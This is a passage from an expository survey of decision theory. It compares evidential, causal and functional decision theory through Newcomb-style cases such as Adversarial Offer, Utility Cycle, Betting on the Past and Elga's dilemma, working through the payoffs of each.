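Suppose the predictor never errs and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, the predictor must have forecast "pay", and the light would then be off if the box held the bill. So if it pays, it is certain to gain $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. An EDT agent that looks at the light will therefore pay for the box whether it is on or off, and will lose $2,000 on average.

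The EDT agent can foresee this, so it pays $2,000 to keep itself from looking at the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway and gains $1,000 on average. The contents of the box do not explain the difference, because a fair coin settled them before the predictor did anything.

Arif Ahmed objects that the comparison is unfair, since the two agents have different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one. If such differences make a comparison of winnings unfair, the original argument against CDT fails as well.

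Weatherson also offers a game in which the agents' beliefs do not differ in this way. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the agent but not to a demon. The agent announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon, who wants to be right, guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted the agent's plan, meaning what the agent would announce on heads and on tails. If the announcement tells the demon nothing about the coin, or comes as a surprise, the demon guesses at random. The agent's payoffs are:

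| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, agent says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, agent says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, agent says Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, every theory recommends Up. On tails, an EDT agent reasons that if it says Up, the demon will have foreseen a plan of always saying Up and will guess at random, for an average payoff of 34. If it says Down, the demon will have foreseen that too and correctly guess tails, for a payoff of 44. The EDT agent therefore says Down, and gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, or 42 on average.

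Causal theorists disagree about what to do on tails, since neither announcement is better under both predictions. If the demon expected Up on tails, Up is worth 34 and Down 22. If it expected Down, Up is worth 40 and Down 44. Some causal theorists follow EDT in such cases, some permit either act, and James Joyce's answer depends on how likely the agent initially thinks each act is. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has a theory on which Up is right, because it is 12 better under one prediction and only 4 worse under the other. An agent that follows this theory always says Up, so the demon always guesses at random, and the agent averages 127.

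The result depends heavily on the payoff of 400. If it were below 60, the EDT agent would do better on average. Yet neither agent considers this payoff when the coin has landed tails, the only case in which they choose differently. Weatherson infers that average winnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, and that defenders of a theory that considers only what can still happen cannot consistently appeal to them. Defenders of FDT can, because FDT compares whole policies. FDT also recommends always saying Up here, since that policy is worth 127 and the alternative is worth 42.

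*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes an EDT agent, John, who pays for good news although he has no later mistake to prevent. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a coloured light, which is red with 90 percent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 percent if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory after each decision, and he is certain that he always decides the same way when he sees red.

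John now sees a red light. If he is someone who refuses to pay, he should be 90 percent confident of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and an earlier green light or a rigged red one would make the present light weaker evidence of torture. His credence in torture is then between 50 and 90 percent, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar, since paying doesn't affect the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that these credences depend on how people should reason after memory loss, which is disputed, and that on one view John has no reason to pay even under EDT.

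### Adversarial Offer

These cases undermine the argument from average winnings, at least when evidentialists use it, but not the charge that others can exploit CDT agents. Newcomb's problem doesn't let anyone exploit a CDT agent, because the agent expects to find the opaque box empty and would pay no more than $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which the agent does pay too much.

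In Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75 percent chance of being right, and the buyer cannot randomize in a way that she is unable to predict.

The box the buyer chooses contains money only if the seller predicted wrong, so its expected contents are 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, and the buyer loses $0.25 on average. EDT and FDT recommend buying nothing.

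CDT uses the buyer's credences before they take their own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be the credence that she predicted no purchase. The three add up to one. Box 1 contains money if she predicted that the buyer would take box 2 or nothing, and likewise for box 2:

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

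The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more. The causal expected value of buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. This holds whatever the buyer thinks the seller predicted, because the seller always leaves money in at least one box. CDT therefore recommends buying a box, and the seller makes an average profit of $0.25.

The buyer regrets the purchase as soon as they have paid, because they now know which box they chose and realise that it is probably empty and worth only $0.75 in expectation.

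The causal reply about different boxes doesn't work here. Suppose 100 CDT agents each buy a box. About 75 find it empty and lose $1, while about 25 find $3 and gain $2, so together they lose about $25. If they had all declined, with the contents of every box unchanged, they would have lost nothing. But in Newcomb's problem, two-boxers would have been $1,000 poorer if they had taken one box and the contents had stayed the same. A causal decision theorist can reply that the buyers with empty boxes should have bought the other box, but this doesn't help a buyer tell which box to choose.

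Oesterheld and Conitzer also give a practical reason to take the case seriously. Someone who thinks they will never meet Newcomb's predictor may lose little by sticking with CDT, even if they think one-boxing is rational. But anyone who can predict CDT agents well enough has an incentive to make them Adversarial Offers.

### Paying to avoid the offer

A causal decision theorist might object that an argument from expected loss begs the question, since the two theories have different rules for calculating expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case into a Dutch book, a set of offers that the agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

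The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether the buyer will accept, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

A CDT agent pays the $0.20 on Monday to avoid the offer. CDT evaluates a future choice as EDT does, so on Monday the agent expects that, if it faces the offer, it will buy a box that is probably empty and lose $0.25 on average. But the agent could have kept all its money for certain by refusing to pay on Monday and refusing to buy a box on Tuesday.

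The causal decision theorist pays on Monday because of what it expects to do on Tuesday. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. An agent that will still follow EDT on Tuesday has no reason to pay, since it expects to decline both boxes.

In a simpler plan, the seller could let the buyer purchase a box and then charge a small fee to undo the sale. But a CDT agent that knew about this second offer might foresee that it would undo the purchase, and so not buy. The seller avoids this problem by making the offer to cancel before the offer to sell. The seller also doesn't need to know more than the buyer, because a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without the seller ever looking inside.

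Abram Demski's post *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes two bets that together guarantee a CDT agent a loss in Death in Damascus. An agent that is equally likely to stay or flee calculates a 50 percent chance of survival, because CDT holds Death's prediction fixed. It will therefore pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. It must place this bet in the same act as choosing a city. After choosing, it concludes that Death has almost certainly predicted its choice, so it accepts 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. If it does survive, the two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies.

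Demski suggests that a bettor can do something similar wherever an agent's causal and evidential expectations differ. A commenter objected that adding bets can change which act is best, and so remove the difference the bettor meant to exploit. Demski answered by making the bets very small. The argument is also weak for acts the agent is very unlikely to perform, because the amount the agent can lose shrinks with the probability of the act. Demski later replaced the post with a revised argument.

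### Making the buyer harder to predict

The seller doesn't need to be right 75 percent of the time, which weakens the objection a causal decision theorist could make that she can't predict the buyer. A CDT agent will buy one of the two boxes, so she could guess which one correctly half the time by chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if her accuracy is ½ + ε, for any ε above zero, she can profit by putting an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes instead of $3. With 55 percent accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. If she uses $2.10, CDT still values at least one of the boxes at $0.05 or more above its price, and she earns about $0.055 per sale on average.

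People are predictable to this extent even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 percent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic program whose code the seller has read is completely predictable. If following CDT required being unpredictable, such a program could not follow CDT.

*When to take one box, when to take two*, the 2026 defence of CDT, makes an objection of this kind to Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance", a related case in which the agent makes decisions in sequence. It argues that only a predictor who simulated people's thoughts could set up that case, and that CDT's advice might then be unstable, but reasonable ways of resolving the instability would lead to a sensible decision. The objection is hard to extend to Adversarial Offer, which only requires a predictor slightly better than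 chance. The same paper argues that ordinary statistical patterns would let a real predictor forecast people's choices well enough to create a genuine Newcomb problem.

Suppose instead that the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller cannot foresee. If the buyer tosses it to pick a box, the box contains $3 half the time and the buyer makes $0.50 on average. But an agent following ordinary CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box that looks better. CDT permits the toss only when both boxes look equally good, and then it also permits choosing alphabetically. If one box always contains an extra cent, the boxes may not look equally good to the agent, in which case CDT does not permit the toss.

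The seller can also discourage coin tossing. If she sees the buyer toss a coin, or detects the equivalent in the buyer's brain, she can empty both boxes before the sale. Tossing a coin would then cause a loss, so CDT recommends against it, and the buyer faces the original problem again. This version gives the seller more power, but Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to consider it less realistic than one in which she only predicts a deliberate choice.

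A choice is ratifiable if CDT still rates it best once the buyer is sure of making it. Requiring ratifiability doesn't help a predictable buyer, because none of the buyer's options is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure of choosing either box would rather have the other one, and a buyer who is sure of buying nothing expects both boxes to contain money and would rather buy one. If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, the only ratifiable option is to choose each box with 50 percent probability. The seller can make this unratifiable too, by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin.

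In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that CDT should use the credences an agent had before deliberating. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an option is rational only if it has the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. Buying a particular box is then never rational, because leaning towards one box makes the other look better, and the buyer should end up undecided between them. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT agent, and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

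If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, Schwarz finds no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, but would also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On either view, CDT no longer recommends the losing purchase, but the buyer still has no reason, in CDT's own terms, to decline. A predictable computer program would therefore get no guidance from CDT, even though declining is obviously sensible.

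### Evaluating plans and using imprecise credences

Another repair keeps the buyer predictable but has CDT evaluate whole plans instead of single choices. On Monday, a plan to decline both offers is better than a plan to pay $0.20, whatever the seller has predicted. An agent that followed the plan it judged best on Monday would therefore avoid the sure loss. It would still buy a box in the original Adversarial Offer, where it makes only one decision and so has no earlier plan to follow.

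It is also unclear how far back the agent should go to find its plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is scanned by a predictor on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If they must follow the plan that CDT would have favoured at their first decision, they should take one box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have affected the scan. Without the peppermint, their first decision would come after the scan, so they should take both. A causal decision theorist is unlikely to want the peppermint to make this difference. In another case, the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the $0.20 from their joint account. The couple have the same beliefs and follow the same theory, but it isn't obvious whether the husband should follow a plan that starts with his wife's choice.

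A buyer with imprecise credences does better. This buyer considers a range of probabilities that box 1 contains money, rather than a single one, and judges each option by its expected value under the least favourable probability. Suppose box 1 has a 25 percent chance of containing money at one end of the range, and box 2 has a 25 percent chance at the other. Buying either box then has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25, while declining is worth zero, so the buyer declines. In Newcomb's problem the same agent takes both boxes, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every point in the range.

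This shows that Adversarial Offer is not by itself an argument for one-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it a "devastating counterexample" to ordinary CDT, but they accept that a causal theorist could change how the theory handles uncertainty and still keep the principle that favours two-boxing.

The change also has a drawback. At least one of the two boxes always contains $3, so the buyer is declining both bets even though at least one is sure to win. Some philosophers think that a rational agent should always accept one of the bets in such a case. If nobody had predicted anything and an agent simply had no idea which box held the money, equally imprecise credences would still lead it to decline both, although tossing a coin to pick a box would earn it $0.50 on average.

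### Paying to change boxes

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow presents a sequence that is a problem even for causal theorists who reject ordinary CDT. It relies on the weaker principle that an agent should choose one option over another if that option would have the higher causal expected value whichever of the two the agent was sure to choose.

In Utility Cycle, the agent will end up with one of three boxes. An 80 percent reliable predictor has forecast which one and filled the boxes accordingly. If the agent's box contains a negative amount, the agent must pay that amount.

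| Forecast | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ends up with A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| Agent ends up with B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| Agent ends up with C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

The agent asks an assistant to fetch box A. Before leaving, the assistant offers to bring B instead for $60, but won't bring C. If the agent were sure it would stay with A, the forecast would probably be A, and the causal expected values would be $0 for A and $70 for B. If it were sure it would switch, the forecast would probably be B, and the values would be −$70 for A and $0 for B. B is better by $70 either way, so the agent should pay $60 to switch. If it had asked for B, it would have paid to switch to C, and if it had asked for C, it would have paid to switch to A.

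The box that the agent ends up with is worth $0 on average, so the agent loses an average of $60 per round. It could have had the same box for nothing by asking for it first and refusing to switch. Knowing about the assistant's offer in advance doesn't help, because whatever the agent asks for, it will want to switch later. An EDT agent stays with its first choice and breaks even.

Gallow thinks the usual reply about worse opportunities fails here, while Schwarz thinks a subtler form of it succeeds. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent both ask for A first, and the predictor has forecast both correctly. The CDT agent will switch to B, so the predictor has put a bill in A. The EDT agent will keep A, so A is empty and causes no loss. On this comparison, the setup favours the EDT agent.

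But we can also compare two agents who end up with the same box. A CDT agent who asks for A and switches to B faces the same boxes as an EDT agent who asks for B and keeps it, but leaves with $60 less. Gallow has the better argument, because this comparison holds fixed everything the agents cannot affect, as causal decision theorists normally require.

Gallow nevertheless defends the causal principle. Gallow compares an agent that cannot bind its future self to a group of people who each act rationally and together ruin a shared pasture, and calls this an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Schwarz objects that such tragedies arise only when people have different interests, whereas the agent in Utility Cycle wants the same total payoff at both stages. The comparison shows how separate choices can add up to a loss, but not why an agent with a single goal should be unable to coordinate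 with itself.

### What a foreseeable loss proves

EDT agents also disagree with their earlier selves, for instance about transparent boxes. Gallow illustrates the cost with a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent chooses a box for an orphan called Oliver. Choosing the first box yields $90 on average and choosing the second yields $20, although the second always contains $10 more than the first. Oliver has seen inside and begs for the second box. Whatever he saw, the agent would take his advice if he described it. Yet an EDT agent would let the organisers take $60 from Oliver in return for keeping him quiet, since $90 − $60 is more than $20.

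Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that inconsistency over time is not always irrational, and that evidentialists cannot criticise CDT for every instance of it. They think the opt-out case is worse because it leads to a sure loss and because nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify a change of mind. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent's advice to itself changes once the predictor has scanned it, because it can no longer influence what is in the box. When the boxes are transparent, an EDT agent's advice changes once it sees what they contain. In the opt-out case, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, before either of the buyer's decisions. The buyer learns nothing new about the prediction before Tuesday, and the only change is that buying a box has become the buyer's present act.

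The second reason distinguishes the opt-out case from Newcomb Coin Toss, where the EDT agent changes its mind because of what it learns from the light. The first reason distinguishes them less well. The EDT agent in Newcomb Coin Toss may win or lose overall, but however the coin lands, paying the $2,000 fee leaves it exactly $2,000 poorer than if it had looked at the light and taken the box for free.

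Both sides could excuse these losses by appealing to a principle from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, on which a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Wells rejects this defence of EDT because CDT agents in Newcomb Coin Toss cannot bind themselves either but still do better, so the inability cannot explain the difference. But an evidentialist can make the same argument about the opt-out case, where EDT agents cannot bind themselves but lose nothing. Gallow concludes that causal theorists must give up Wells's argument against EDT if they want to excuse their own losses in Utility Cycle.

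The principle gives no protection in the original Adversarial Offer, where the buyer makes only one decision and has no later self to bind.

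## Arguments from the nature of causation and determinism

Clifton's second reason for looking beyond CDT is that causation is a difficult concept. One complaint is that philosophers don't agree on what causation is. Another is that CDT gives bad advice when the past and the laws of nature already determine what the agent will do. This complaint would count against CDT even if everyone agreed about causation.

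### Whether CDT needs causation

Bertrand Russell wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause" because of its misleading associations. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* mentions this as a point in favour of EDT, whose formula needs only credences and utilities. On its own, Russell's objection is a weak reason to give up CDT. People who define causation differently still agree that studying helps students pass exams, and CDT usually needs only judgments of this kind.

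Two people could both follow CDT and choose differently in Newcomb's problem because they disagree about what causes what. Peter Menzies and Huw Price set out an agency theory of causation in 1993, in which causes are things that people could use to control other things. If A and B would still be correlated when a free agent controlled A directly, then B depends causally on A. By that test, one-boxing arguably causes the predictor to have filled the box, so CDT would recommend it. Price (2011) uses Newcomb problems to motivate a modestly subjective view of causation.

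CDT may not need causation. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a case in which an agent and Mary each have a button. The first press today will improve the world tomorrow, and later presses do nothing. The agent may press before 8 p.m. and is certain that Mary will press shortly afterwards. Pressing would cause the improvement, but the improvement would happen anyway. CDT recommends pressing if it means "choose the act with the best effects", but it treats both options as equally good if it means "choose the act that would have the best outcome". The second verdict seems right for an agent that doesn't care who improves the world.

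The philosopher Brian Hedden concludes that we should replace CDT with a counterfactual decision theory, which uses "if … were" statements and doesn't mention causes. Dmitri Gallow replies that this is CDT, because its founders formulated it with such statements. Jordan Howard Sobel's version does mention causes. *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* explains that, for Sobel, there are two ways a state can be what would obtain if the agent acted: the state already obtains and the act would leave it so, or it doesn't obtain and the act would bring it about. His version also treats the two options in the button case as equally good.

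Even if Gallow is right that CDT doesn't need a definition of causation, it still needs an account of what else would have been different if the agent had acted differently, and that is hard to give in a deterministic world.

### Betting on the Past

In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time fix everything that happens at every other time. Many philosophers think people in such a world could still act freely. Arif Ahmed's Betting on the Past, which appears in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, is about an agent who shares this view and is certain that determinism is true.

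Suzie must accept one of two bets on P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie cannot affect the distant past or the laws, so CDT gives P the same probability whichever bet it is evaluating. If that probability is p, the values are:

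- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT prefers Bet 1 by $9 whatever p is. But P is false if Suzie raises her hand, which takes Bet 1, and true if she lowers it, which takes Bet 2. Anyone who takes Bet 1 therefore knows beforehand that they will lose a dollar. EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, because either bet pays $11 more if P is true than if it is false, and this outweighs Bet 2's causal disadvantage of $9.

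The payoffs have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. Ahmed thinks the new case is more persuasive because many thoughtful people would take both boxes even from an infallible predictor, while everyone he tried the bets on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. The case also doesn't require anyone to believe in a supernatural predictor, and plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

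Ahmed argues that Bet 1 is a bet against the laws of nature. Suppose Suzie in fact lowers her hand. On Lewis's account of "if … were" statements, the most similar possible world in which she raises it has the same past as ours until just before she acts, when a small violation of our laws, perhaps an extra neuron firing, makes her hand go up. P is still true in that world, so she wins $10. Bet 1 pays out only in worlds with such a violation, so taking it amounts to staking $1 at 10 to 1 on something Suzie is certain will not happen.

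Ahmed argues that CDT as it stands does not let a causal theorist delete the impossible outcomes from the table, which would leave −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. Until Suzie decides, she has some credence in P, and CDT uses that credence to evaluate both bets. The agency theory of causation would allow CDT to recommend Bet 2, because it implies that Suzie's act affects the past. But then every human act would affect all the past events that determined it, and Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is still about causation.

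Ahmed also gives a case against CDT that doesn't assume determinism, so it can't be answered by saying that nobody in a deterministic world makes real choices. He imagines laws that leave some room for chance, and a proposition Q about the distant past that is 20 percent likely if Suzie raises her hand and 80 percent likely if she lowers it. Raising it wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not. Lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. CDT recommends raising it, although that loses 20 cents on average and lowering it gains 20 cents.

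James Joyce defends the causal choice for an agent who is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. Joyce argues that if determinism is true, the agent could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. The agent should therefore consider only what will happen if determinism is false. Kment tests this argument with a bet on whether determinism is true. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, it seems that even someone who is almost sure determinism is true should bet on indeterminism.

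### Elga's dilemma

A better version of CDT may not avoid these problems. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory of a very broad kind can give both answers that most causal theorists want. The proof uses two decision problems in which the agent either raises a hand or does not. The agent has credence above one half in D, the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold.

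- In Betting on the Laws, the agent raises a hand to endorse D and keeps it down to deny D. All the agent wants is to endorse a truth or deny a falsehood.
- In Newcomb on the Past, H says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent raises a hand now. The agent greatly wants H to be true and slightly prefers not to raise a hand.

Elga shows that three attractive claims are inconsistent:

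1. **Bet.** The agent should endorse D in Betting on the Laws. D is more likely true than false, and the agent cannot affect whether it is true.
2. **Two-box.** The agent should keep the hand down in Newcomb on the Past. H is about 1900, and keeping the hand down is slightly better whether H is true or false.
3. **Suppositional.** Some theory that gives both answers values each act by its expected outcome on the supposition that the agent performs it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT all work this way, with different rules for supposing.

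P_raise denotes the agent's probabilities on the supposition that they raise a hand, and P_down denotes their probabilities on the supposition that they keep it down.

- If D is true and the agent raises a hand, H must be true. So P_raise(H) is at least P_raise(D).
- Two-box has to hold however much more the agent cares about H than about the hand. So P_down(H) must be at least P_raise(H).
- If H is true and the agent keeps the hand down, D must be false. So P_down(not-D) is at least P_down(H).

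Together these imply that P_down(not-D) is at least P_raise(D), so denying D is at least as good as endorsing it. Bet says the opposite.

Evidential theorists reject Two-box. Causal theorists can't do so as easily, and Elga, who is one, doesn't say which claim to give up. The proof's only assumption about how the agent supposes an act is that the result is a set of probabilities in which the act is certain, so it also applies to suppositional theories that nobody has yet proposed.

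### What the causal replies give up

According to Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism*, the underlying difficulty is that we cannot vary the agent's choice while holding fixed both the past and the laws. Lewis's account holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary. Cian Dorr argues for holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary, so that if an agent who kept her hand down had raised it, the distant past would have been slightly different. Schwarz's *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that, on Dorr's account, a counterfactual version of causal decision theory gives the advice Ahmed wants.

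Kment shows that this only changes which bets cause trouble. Suppose Suzie's bets are about whether the past that actually occurred, combined with whatever the laws are, determines that she lowers her hand. If we hold the laws fixed, this proposition would have the same truth value whichever way she moved her hand. With the same payoffs as before, CDT again recommends the bet that is certain to lose.

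In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024), Fusco objects that Elga's proof uses the same credences for both problems. As an agent becomes confident of keeping the hand down, it also becomes confident that H is false, because it thinks D is probably true. The prizes in Newcomb on the Past push it towards keeping the hand down, while those in Betting on the Laws can push it towards raising the hand. The agent starts both problems with the same credences, but by the time it acts, its credences in one problem differ from those in the other, so the inequalities in the proof no longer combine.

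If a single hand movement is the agent's choice in both problems, the agent cannot have two sets of credences. Fusco replies that the combined prizes then create a new decision problem. If the prize for being right about D is larger than the prize for keeping the hand down, neither act is better in every case, and CDT's commitment to two-boxing doesn't determine what to do.

Fusco's approach allows an agent to choose any act that would look best once the agent was sure of choosing it. Suppose a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the agent would go there. Each option looks best to someone sure of choosing it, so Fusco's theory permits staying for the $10, while EDT recommends going for the $15. The reply also doesn't help with Betting on the Past, because CDT prefers Bet 1 by $9 whatever credences Suzie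 ends up with.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, change the theory so that it recommends Bet 2. In their selective CDT, the agent evaluates each act in three steps:

1. Set aside every dependency hypothesis under which the act would violate the laws of nature.
2. Increase the credences in the remaining hypotheses proportionally, so that they add up to one.
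3. Calculate the act's causal expected utility with these credences.

This leaves only the case where P is false for Bet 1 and only the case where P is true for Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, a mistaken prediction would not violate any law, so the agent sets no cases aside and takes both boxes.

In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon accepts that causal decision theory handles Ahmed's cases but doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. The difficulty arises when the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction. A mistaken prediction would then violate the laws, so the only possible outcomes are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Causal theorists who want everyone to take both boxes cannot accept that result.

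Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure the agent must be that an outcome would violate the laws. If the agent must be certain, someone who is 99 percent sure should still take Bet 1 and almost certainly lose a dollar. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and a tiny change in credence near that threshold could reverse the advice.

Selective CDT does not by itself give the right answer when the bet is about the laws. For these bets, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests either describing them differently or letting "if … were" statements refer to impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same but the agent acts differently.

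Kment objects that the two kinds of bet then need separate repairs, and that neither repair handles a further case. A coin tossed yesterday had a 40 percent chance of landing heads. Suzie, who is still certain of determinism, wins $1 for raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and $1 for lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could win or lose without violating a law, so selective CDT sets nothing aside. It recommends raising, which has an expected value of 0.6p + 0.4 by its calculation, against 0.6p for lowering. But P is false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it, so she wins 40 percent of the time by raising it and 60 percent by lowering it.

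Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, considers a wider group of cases, in which agents know in advance something about the consequences of their choice. Gallow argues that these cases raise no new problems for CDT, because some raise no problem, some raise familiar problems in a new form, and others raise problems for our theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently. The last diagnosis fits Schwarz's point about the past and the laws. But Elga's proof limits how far a better theory of supposition could help, because it covers every rule that gives an act one set of probabilities over possible worlds.

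A causal theorist could instead let the rule change with the problem, holding the laws fixed when the bet is about the laws and holding the past fixed when the bet is about the past. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* develops a context-dependent version of CDT. Elga considers this approach worth exploring but thinks it is hard to say in general which rule applies, especially when a bet is about both the past and the laws.

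### Kment's hybrid of CDT and EDT

Kment explicitly gives up the view that agents should two-box in every Newcomb problem. On Kment's theory, an agent should hold fixed all the facts that its decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. Kment still needs the concept of causation, but only to identify which facts to hold fixed.

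The result is a mixture of the two older theories. Let Det be the claim that the unaffected facts settle whether the agent does a, and let ◊a be the claim that they are compatible with a. The value of a is

W(a) = P(Det | ◊a) · V(a | Det) + P(not-Det | ◊a) · U(a | not-Det)

V and U are the values that EDT and CDT assign. The agent calculates V on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine the act and U on the assumption that they don't, then weights each value by how likely its assumption is if the act is possible. Suzie is certain that the past and the laws determine her act, so only V counts and she takes Bet 2.

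In Newcomb's problem, the theory recommends one box to an agent who is certain that earlier facts determine its choice, and both boxes to an agent who is certain that they do not. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate and the agent has a credence of one half that the opaque box is full. If the agent is certain that its choice is undetermined, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If it is certain that its choice is determined, the values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in EDT.

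Critics object to the sudden change between these cases. Under the theory, an agent should still take both boxes even if it thinks that earlier facts make one of its acts 99.99 percent likely without determining it. Kment replies that the change follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible. Under determinism, only one act is possible, so an agent that learns one-boxing is possible can infer that it will one-box and that the million is probably there. If neither act is determined, both are possible, and learning this gives the agent no evidence about what is in the box.

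For agents who are unsure about determinism, the case for one-boxing strengthens gradually as their credence in determinism rises, but a very low credence is enough to make one-boxing better. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either act, and the predictor is 99 percent accurate whether or not determinism is true. One-boxing is then better if P(Det | ◊a) exceeds about 0.1 percent, which requires a credence in determinism of only about 0.2 percent. Most people who have considered the matter have a higher credence than that, so in practice they should usually take one box under Kment's theory.

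Another of Kment's examples is harder to accept. An agent wants to say something true about whether a deterministic theory L is correct, and thinks there are three possibilities:

- With probability 60 percent, L is true and the past determines that the agent denies it.
- With probability 10 percent, L is true and the past determines that the agent asserts it.
- With probability 30 percent, L is false, and the agent has a one-in-seven chance of asserting it.

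To evaluate asserting L, Kment's agent rules out the first possibility, in which asserting L is impossible. That leaves a probability of 10/40, or one quarter, that L is true. To evaluate denying L, it rules out the second possibility, which leaves a probability of 30/90, or one third, that L is false. The agent should therefore deny L, although it is 70 percent confident that L is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But among agents in this situation, those who assert L are right 70 percent of the time, and those who deny it are right only 30 percent of the time. EDT recommends asserting L.

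### A quantum version of Newcomb's problem

In 2010 the physicist Eric Cavalcanti described a quantum analogue of Newcomb's problem that doesn't depend on determinism or on a predictor. He argued that a CDT agent with any credence in certain causal explanations of quantum phenomena should bet against the predictions of quantum mechanics in some feasible experiments, whatever evidence it gathers.

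A standard example from physics shows how this could happen. A source sends two linked photons to distant detectors. Each detector has three settings and gives one of two results. The results always match when the settings are the same, and match a quarter of the time when the settings differ. Suppose both photons carry the same instructions, which fix the result for each setting. There are three settings but only two possible results, so at least one pair of different settings would produce a match.

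An agent may now choose any pair of different settings and pay $1 for a bet that returns $3.50 if the results match. Whichever pair the agent chooses, the results match a quarter of the time, so the bet returns $0.875 on average and an EDT agent declines it. But suppose a CDT agent believes that the instructions exist, that its choice of settings doesn't affect them, and that some earlier event correlates them with the settings it will choose. It ignores this correlation when it values the bets, so its probabilities of a match for the three pairs add up to at least one, and at least one pair has a probability of a third or more. It values a bet on that pair at about $1.17 or more and accepts, much as a CDT agent buys a box in Adversarial Offer.

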